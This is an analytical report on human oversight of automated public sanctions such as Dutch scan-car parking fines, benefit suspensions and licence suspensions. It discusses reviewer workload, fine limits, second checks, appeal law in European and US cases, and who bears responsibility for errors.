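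Extra time won't necessarily make the work bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to get wrong. The researchers studied how people experienced the task, not how many errors they caught. Still, reviewers who find their work pointless are unlikely to stay careful for years, and knowing where the software tends to fail would help them decide what to check first.

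### Circuit breakers and overnight re-checks

A circuit breaker is an automatic limit that stops sanctions from accumulating against one person. If a car receives a third fine in a week, its owner may be refusing to pay, but the city may also have failed to record her new plate number. A reviewer cannot detect that error from one photograph, and each fine may look valid on its own.

Of the nine municipalities that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens surveyed in January 2025, five had a circuit breaker, three had none and one gave an unclear answer. Their rules vary widely. Suppose a resident's permit is missing from the register, and the scan car passes her parked car twice a day for two weeks. The table shows how many fines she could get under some of the municipalities' rules, and what they would cost at €78.80 each, excluding the parking tax.

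| Rule | Fines in two weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 28 | €2,206 |
| One a day | 14 | €1,103 |
| One, then three days without fines, then one a day while officials contact the owner | Up to 11 | €867 |
| Three in two weeks, then an investigation | 3 | €236 |

The authority criticises one large city's limit of five fines a day as far too weak, because a driver could receive 15 in under three days. That city also limits fines to one a day at the same location and looks into permit holders who receive three in a week, which would help this resident more than the five-a-day limit. One municipality without a limit told the authority that it was up to residents to get in touch.

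The authority wants municipalities to decide how much harm a mistake may do before a person must step in, and to set the limit accordingly. In one large city, a car with more than five unpaid fines can be clamped, which costs €158, and then towed for another €461. A limit of three fines would stop a registration error before it led to clamping, but some people who deliberately don't pay would also get fewer fines. The limit wouldn't help someone who receives a single wrong fine.

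An office could apply the same idea to its whole system. If a program that normally proposes 200 suspensions a week suddenly proposes 2,000, the office could hold them all until somebody finds out why. This check might have flagged the wrongful tickets on the New York bus route within days.

Dutch parking companies can also repeat the register search at night, which they call a *nachtrun* ("night run"). If the payment system was down for an update when the scan car passed, the payment may have reached the register by the evening, and the company can drop the fine before sending it. This costs almost nothing and delays the notice by a day at most. It can't help a disabled driver whose paper permit was never in the register, or a resident whose new plate was never saved there.

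### When the second check is also a machine

The night run works because something may have changed since the first search. Other automated checks need a similar advantage, or they will repeat the first system's mistakes. Suppose 5,000 proposed suspensions are wrong, 3,000 of them because of a gap in the travel records. A second program catches 80 per cent of errors in tests, but it reads the same travel records. It will probably catch none of those 3,000 mistakes and about 1,600 of the other 2,000, so its real catch rate is about 32 per cent.

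A different model, or even a person, may repeat the first model's mistakes, because some cases mislead both people and software. In Berger and colleagues' simulation, the second person never saw the AI's answer. Yet when the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person gave the same answer as the AI more than half the time. A second check helps most when it uses other evidence. HMRC's payroll records would have provided such evidence about parents who had supposedly emigrated.

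A language model could read a claimant's letters and flag anything that contradicts a proposed suspension. But the way the system that proposed the suspension presents its work might sway the model. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that long, thorough-looking explanations could either make errors harder for such a checker to spot or make it reject more proposals, including correct ones. An office would have to plant both wrong and correct proposals to find out which happens with its own checker.

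It is safer to let a second program stop a sanction or send it to an official than to let it give final approval. A false alarm takes a few minutes of an official's time, while a wrongly approved suspension may leave a claimant without money for rent. This arrangement can still make review worse if officials start to assume that anything the second program hasn't flagged is right.

### Trying a change on half the cases

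Hardly any of these redesigns is supported by evidence from real sanctions, so an office should test one before relying on it. It could randomly assign incoming proposals to the old procedure or the new one, and plant wrong and correct cases in both. It would then compare the share of wrong sanctions each procedure stops, the share of correct ones it stops, and the time it takes.

With 200 wrong seeds in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the catch rates is about 9 percentage points. If the old procedure catches 30 per cent and the new one 45 per cent, the improvement is probably real. If the new one catches 36 per cent, the office needs more seeds to tell whether it is better.

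## Appeals, responsibility and the case for open automation

All these redesigns try to stop a wrong sanction before it goes out. An agency can instead let a program issue the sanction and rely on appeals to correct mistakes. Courts in Europe and the United States already accept a later appeal in place of a prior check for many penalties that officials impose, and their conditions show what such an appeal must offer.

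### Punishing first and hearing the case later

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to a hearing before an independent tribunal, which a tax office or parking department is not. The European Court of Human Rights' *A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011) explains when such a body may still impose a fine. Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini, a company that sold diabetes tests, €6 million for price-fixing. The court held that an administrative body may punish first, provided that the company can then go to a court with "full jurisdiction", meaning the power to change the decision in every respect, on the facts as well as the law.

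The rule builds on the 1984 case of Öztürk, a driver in Germany. Germany had taken minor traffic offences out of its criminal law, and its authorities were issuing around five million fines a year. The judges ruled that his offence still counted as criminal under Article 6, however small the fine, because the fine served to punish and deter. But they accepted that a country may spare its courts so many minor cases, as long as drivers can challenge the decision before a proper tribunal.

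Neither judgment dealt with computers, but if Article 6 doesn't require a tribunal to make the first decision, there is no obvious reason why it would require a person to make it. Article 22 of the GDPR would still require a law that permits the automation.

It is less certain how full the later review must be. The Italian court that first heard Menarini's case called its own review "weak", because it could check whether the authority's technical assessment was logical but could not replace it. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless ruled, by six votes to one, that there was no violation. It noted that the Italian courts had examined the evidence and the proportionality of the authority's choices, and could have replaced the fine. Austria lost a similar dispute, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2013). Its agricultural board had imposed surcharges of 10 or 60 per cent on slaughterhouses,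 and the courts that heard their appeals couldn't fully review those decisions.

The scope of a tribunal's review matters for someone like Jonas, who filed his tax return late because he was caring for his dying father. A tribunal that could check only the filing date and the amount would have to uphold his penalty, while one with full jurisdiction could accept his excuse.

American law weighs the value of a hearing before a decision takes effect against its cost, using a test from the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. It sent him its reasons, considered his written reply and stopped the payments. He could get a full hearing only afterwards. The Court considered what he stood to lose and how likely the procedure was to produce a mistake that another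 safeguard would prevent. It weighed these against the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability decisions mostly depended on doctors' reports, so an earlier hearing would add little, and that anyone who won later would receive full back pay. It distinguished his case from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required a hearing before the state stopped welfare payments. Someone who depends on welfare may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits".

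The length of the wait weakens the argument about back pay. More than a year passed between the last payment and a decision after a hearing. According to 1965 figures cited in the judgment, families of disabled workers had a median income of $2,836 and median savings of $940, equal to about four months' income. The Court admitted that a mistake could cause significant hardship, but expected other public assistance to help.

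### What an appeal needs

An appeal can replace a prior check only if people know what to dispute. Eldridge received the agency's reasons, and a representative of his choice could read the medical file. A driver needs the plate, place, time and photographs. Marta's notice should say that the tax office compared her filing date with the deadline and had no information about her reasons. She would then know that the hospital's letter could change the result.

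She also needs time. If she has 14 days to object and spends them in hospital, the deadline may pass before she opens the notice. The office should accept a late objection from someone who had a good reason for missing the deadline.

Nobody should have to pay a fine until their appeal is decided. Menarini paid its €6 million fine in January 2004, and Italy's highest court rejected its final appeal only in March 2008. A large company may be able to wait four years for a refund, but a benefit claimant can't go without food money for even four weeks. When the sanction is a benefit cut, suspending it means the agency keeps paying during the appeal. If the claimant loses, the agency can try to recover the money, though it probably won't get all of it back.

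Finally, the person who hears the appeal needs the power to decide the whole case again. According to LINDA.nl, Amsterdam sometimes cancels a fine on appeal out of leniency, even when the city made no mistake, for example when a driver paid but typed the wrong plate, or didn't realise that the street was in two parking zones.

Abiri argues that remedies should correct the rules as well as the individual result. If Jonas wins, the tax office should recognise care for a dying parent as an excuse and look for other people it penalised in the same situation. Otherwise each of them would have to win their own appeal on the same grounds.

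### Where appeals fail

Appeals do nothing for people who never object. The Dutch data protection authority estimates that drivers contest only about one in six scan-car fines. Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a right to later human review puts the burden of seeking it on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to do so.

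A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

share of wrong sanctions corrected = share of wrongly sanctioned people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

If 40 per cent of wrongly sanctioned people appeal and 75 per cent of them win, appeals correct 30 per cent of the wrong sanctions. Reviewers who caught 30 per cent of wrong sanctions would stop as many, before anyone received a notice. If only one in six people appeals, the share corrected on appeal falls to 12.5 per cent. People with a good case are more likely to object, so the Dutch figure probably understates how often wrongly fined drivers appeal, but nobody has measured that rate.

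Early-payment discounts can make it sensible to pay a wrong fine. Suppose a city halves an €80 fine for drivers who pay within 14 days, and those who object lose the discount. A driver with a 37 per cent chance of winning, the success rate in The Hague, can expect to pay 0.63 × €80, or about €50, if she objects, but only €40 if she pays early. Even ignoring her time, she would need a better than even chance of winning for objecting to be worth it. The city can remove this pressure by offering the discount again after an unsuccessful objection.

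A pay-first rule, which requires people to pay before they can appeal, is harsher. Someone with only €50 can't contest an €80 fine, however strong her evidence. Austria's anonymous orders also discourage challenges, because a driver who doesn't pay risks a higher fine.

An automated appeal can also repeat the original mistake. If a program checks a driver's objection against the same parking register, it will again find no payment and reject her explanation that she was unloading. She may take the rejection as confirmation that she was wrong. The French and Finnish limits on automated appeals guard against such rejections.

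Green doubts that even a human reviewer would help much, because people are poor at judging when to override an algorithm. That seems too pessimistic for appeals, where appellants can supply facts that neither the program nor the first reviewer had. An official who reads the hospital's letter can decide whether Marta had a reasonable excuse without assessing the program.

### A human decision before serious sanctions

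One response to these failures is to require a person to decide before any serious sanction takes effect. Green cites Binns (2020), who argues that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. In Jonas's case, that means considering what a son could reasonably do in those weeks.

Another argument concerns due process, the right to a fair procedure. Citron (2008), also cited by Green, warned that automated systems often give people no notice and no real way to inspect or challenge a decision. An official who has to decide and give reasons can at least tell the claimant what to contest. The official can also answer for the decision, which addresses what Abiri calls "governance by no one".

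According to Green, Citron believes that agencies may automate decisions that follow set rules, but that decisions under broader standards need human discretion. She also called for "technological due process", meaning safeguards designed for decisions made by code. Better notices and records could provide some of these safeguards without requiring a person to make the decision first.

Human discretion can also make decisions worse. Green reviews studies from several US jurisdictions in which judges often rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These judges had real authority to disagree with the tool, unlike an official who only clicks "approve", but using it did not make the process fairer.

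Supporters of human decisions can reply that an agency can study its officials' choices and correct such patterns. Green himself recommends checking overrides for racial disparities. Removing officials' discretion would also remove the chance of an exception for a claimant with an unusual case. But this reply depends on officials having the time and evidence to decide cases properly instead of just signing them off, and the agency would have to pay for that.

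### Public justification in place of assumed oversight

Green doubts that requiring human oversight provides much protection. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely. After comparing the policies with research on how people use algorithms, he concluded that people can't reliably do what these policies ask.

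The survey establishes what the policies require, but Green relies on other people's research to judge how well oversight works. Much of that research concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. He acknowledges a counterexample in the Allegheny call screeners, who overrode many wrong scores. The evidence seems too mixed to show that people can't oversee algorithms at all, but it does support making agencies prove that their own arrangement works.

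Green also argues that requiring human oversight lets leaders and vendors shift blame to people with little power. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the human operators. The police chief called the investigation "sloppy", and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief and the vendors had chosen to introduce the system, and the chief had said it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

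The detective was partly to blame because he could have investigated more carefully. But disciplining him did not address the decision to use such an unreliable system. Green links the case to Elish (2019), who describes a long pattern of blaming operators for failures that more powerful people helped to create.

He proposes requiring the agency to justify the whole system before using it. The agency would first show that the use is acceptable, because he thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, should be banned however accurate they are. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it would test that too, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would carry it out.

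The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and decide whether to approve the system. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to publish a report and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Council approval could become a formality as well. Members might approve a 200-page report they hadn't read, and officials could then defend every mistake by pointing to the vote. Approval would not help Jonas either, since a system can work well on average and still penalise him wrongly.

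Green can reply that the report gives the public something to check. If the tax office promised that reviewers would catch 80 per cent of wrong penalties and later tests show they catch 30 per cent, the council can stop the system. He also wants monitoring to continue after approval. In Spatola's experiments, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Officials who pass a test in their first week might therefore fail it a year later. Individuals would still need appeals under Green's proposal.

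### Open automation of small penalties

For some penalties, an agency could drop human sign-off. Under strict liability, a breach counts whatever the person intended, so a driver who forgot to pay for parking owes the same as one who chose not to. The agency could say openly that a program issues these small fines, and spend the money it saves on better appeals and compensation.

Green similarly thinks governments should rely mainly or solely on an algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

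The strongest reason for open automation is that staff may do more good by deciding appeals than by reviewing fines before they are issued. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 proposed fines are wrong. Reviewers who spend ten seconds on each proposal use about 278 hours, and if they catch 10 per cent of the mistakes, they stop 200 wrong fines. The same hours would be enough for about 1,667 appeals of ten minutes each. If 800 wrongly fined drivers appeal, along with 867 others, and officials recognise nine in ten of the wrong fines, they cancel 720 wrong fines.

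These numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. Reviewers with a catch rate of 50 per cent would stop 1,000 wrong fines, and those drivers would never receive a notice. An office therefore needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate and its appeal take-up before it can make this argument.

Even in the favourable example, 1,280 drivers are left with a wrong fine. A small fine can also be serious for someone with no savings, and a simple rule may have exceptions that the program can't detect, such as unloading or a disabled permit.

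The agency can answer part of this objection by looking for mistakes that nobody contests. It can make a fresh decision on a sample of fines, limit how many a car can receive, and refund everyone affected by the same fault. It can also compensate people for their trouble. At €25 for each cancelled fine, the 720 successful appeals would cost €18,000, which would give the agency a reason to fix the cause. But if only people who appeal get this money, the agency can also save money by making appeals difficult. It should therefore also compensate people whose wrongful fines it finds through its own checks.

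### A parking fine, a lost benefit and a suspended licence

The three approaches lead to different rules for these sanctions.

| Sanction | Human decision first | Public justification | Open automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Not needed for a single small fine | The city publishes its error rates and seeks approval | Suitable where exceptions are rare and an appeal suspends payment |
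| Benefit cancellation | Needed before the money stops | The agency shows that its process follows the law and that officials can change the result | Unsuitable |
| Licence suspension | Needed if facts or hardship are in dispute | The agency tests its records and its arrangements for hardship | Possible only for a short suspension based on reliable convictions |

A parking fine is usually refundable, so the loss from waiting is small. But the risk of error is substantial, since Dutch municipalities cancelled about 10 per cent of scan-car fines after objections. Sending an officer to every car would be expensive, but a city can decide where to send them based on the facts the software lacks. It could automate fines in a car park where loading isn't allowed and keep officers for shopping streets, where a driver may be carrying boxes indoors. It would still need to deal with disabled permits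 in both places.

A benefit cancellation is much harder to put right later. Dean, who arrived five hours late for his appointment, would lose his income for at least four weeks. US law doesn't apply to him in Australia, but the *Eldridge* test helps to weigh his potential loss against the work of checking each case. His position resembles that of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. The department's own review suggested that about two-thirds of those affected by the unlawful cancellations should have kept their payments. An extra hour of an official's time for each of the 985 cancellations would have added up to less than a year's work for one full-time employee. Since the law also gives officials a choice, a person should make that choice before the payment stops.

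Driving licences fall between these cases, as the US Supreme Court's *Dixon v. Love* (1977) shows. Illinois gave drivers points for traffic offences, and its rules required it to revoke a licence after three suspensions within ten years. Love, a truck driver, received a notice on 3 June that he would lose his licence on 6 June, and he could have a hearing only afterwards.

The Court upheld this largely automatic system. It acknowledged that, unlike Eldridge, a wrongly suspended driver can't be fully compensated later. But Love had been able to defend himself in court against each traffic conviction and didn't dispute any of them, so an earlier hearing would only have let him ask for leniency. The Court also praised fixed rules because they treat similar drivers equally, and gave weight to removing dangerous drivers from the road promptly.

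This reasoning would be much weaker if the points came from automated camera fines that owners had paid without a hearing. The suspension would then turn a series of small, unchecked penalties into a serious one. A program might correctly add up 12 points even though six were for offences the owner's brother committed. A person should therefore check who was driving before the licence is suspended, even if the original fines were too small to justify that work.

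The timing of the hearing matters too. Illinois offered hardship permits, but Love's took 45 days to arrive, although a court had temporarily blocked the revocation. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that required suspension without a prior hearing but gave drivers one immediately afterwards. That arrangement would protect a driver whose job depends on her licence better than a permit that takes six weeks. In Europe, penalty points and driving disqualifications may count as criminal under Article 6, according to legalblog.ie, in which case drivers must also be able to get full review by a court.

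### When everyone blames someone else

Suppose a faulty software update deletes 2,000 parking permits, and an employee of the city's contractor approves the resulting fines. The city blames the contractor, the contractor blames the software vendor, and the vendor points out that a person approved every fine. The fined residents can't see the contracts or the logs, so they shouldn't have to work out who caused the error before they get their money back.

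The sanction is legally the city's, even if a contractor issued it. The city should cancel the fines, refund the money and then try to recover its costs from the contractor or vendor. Article 82 of the GDPR treats compensation for data protection breaches similarly. If several organisations are responsible for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares. The victim must still show that a breach harmed them, so Article 82 doesn't provide compensation for every wrong fine.

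Whether the employee deserves blame is a separate question from who pays. If she had time to check and ignored a permit visible in the photograph, discipline may be fair. If the permit had disappeared from the register and she had no other evidence, she couldn't have found the mistake. If her manager required 720 approvals an hour, the manager is more responsible for the missing check than she is.

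The city should also read its software contract before it relies on her signature. If the contract excuses the vendor from liability for any fine "approved by a human operator", her click would legally protect the vendor even though its update caused the mistake.
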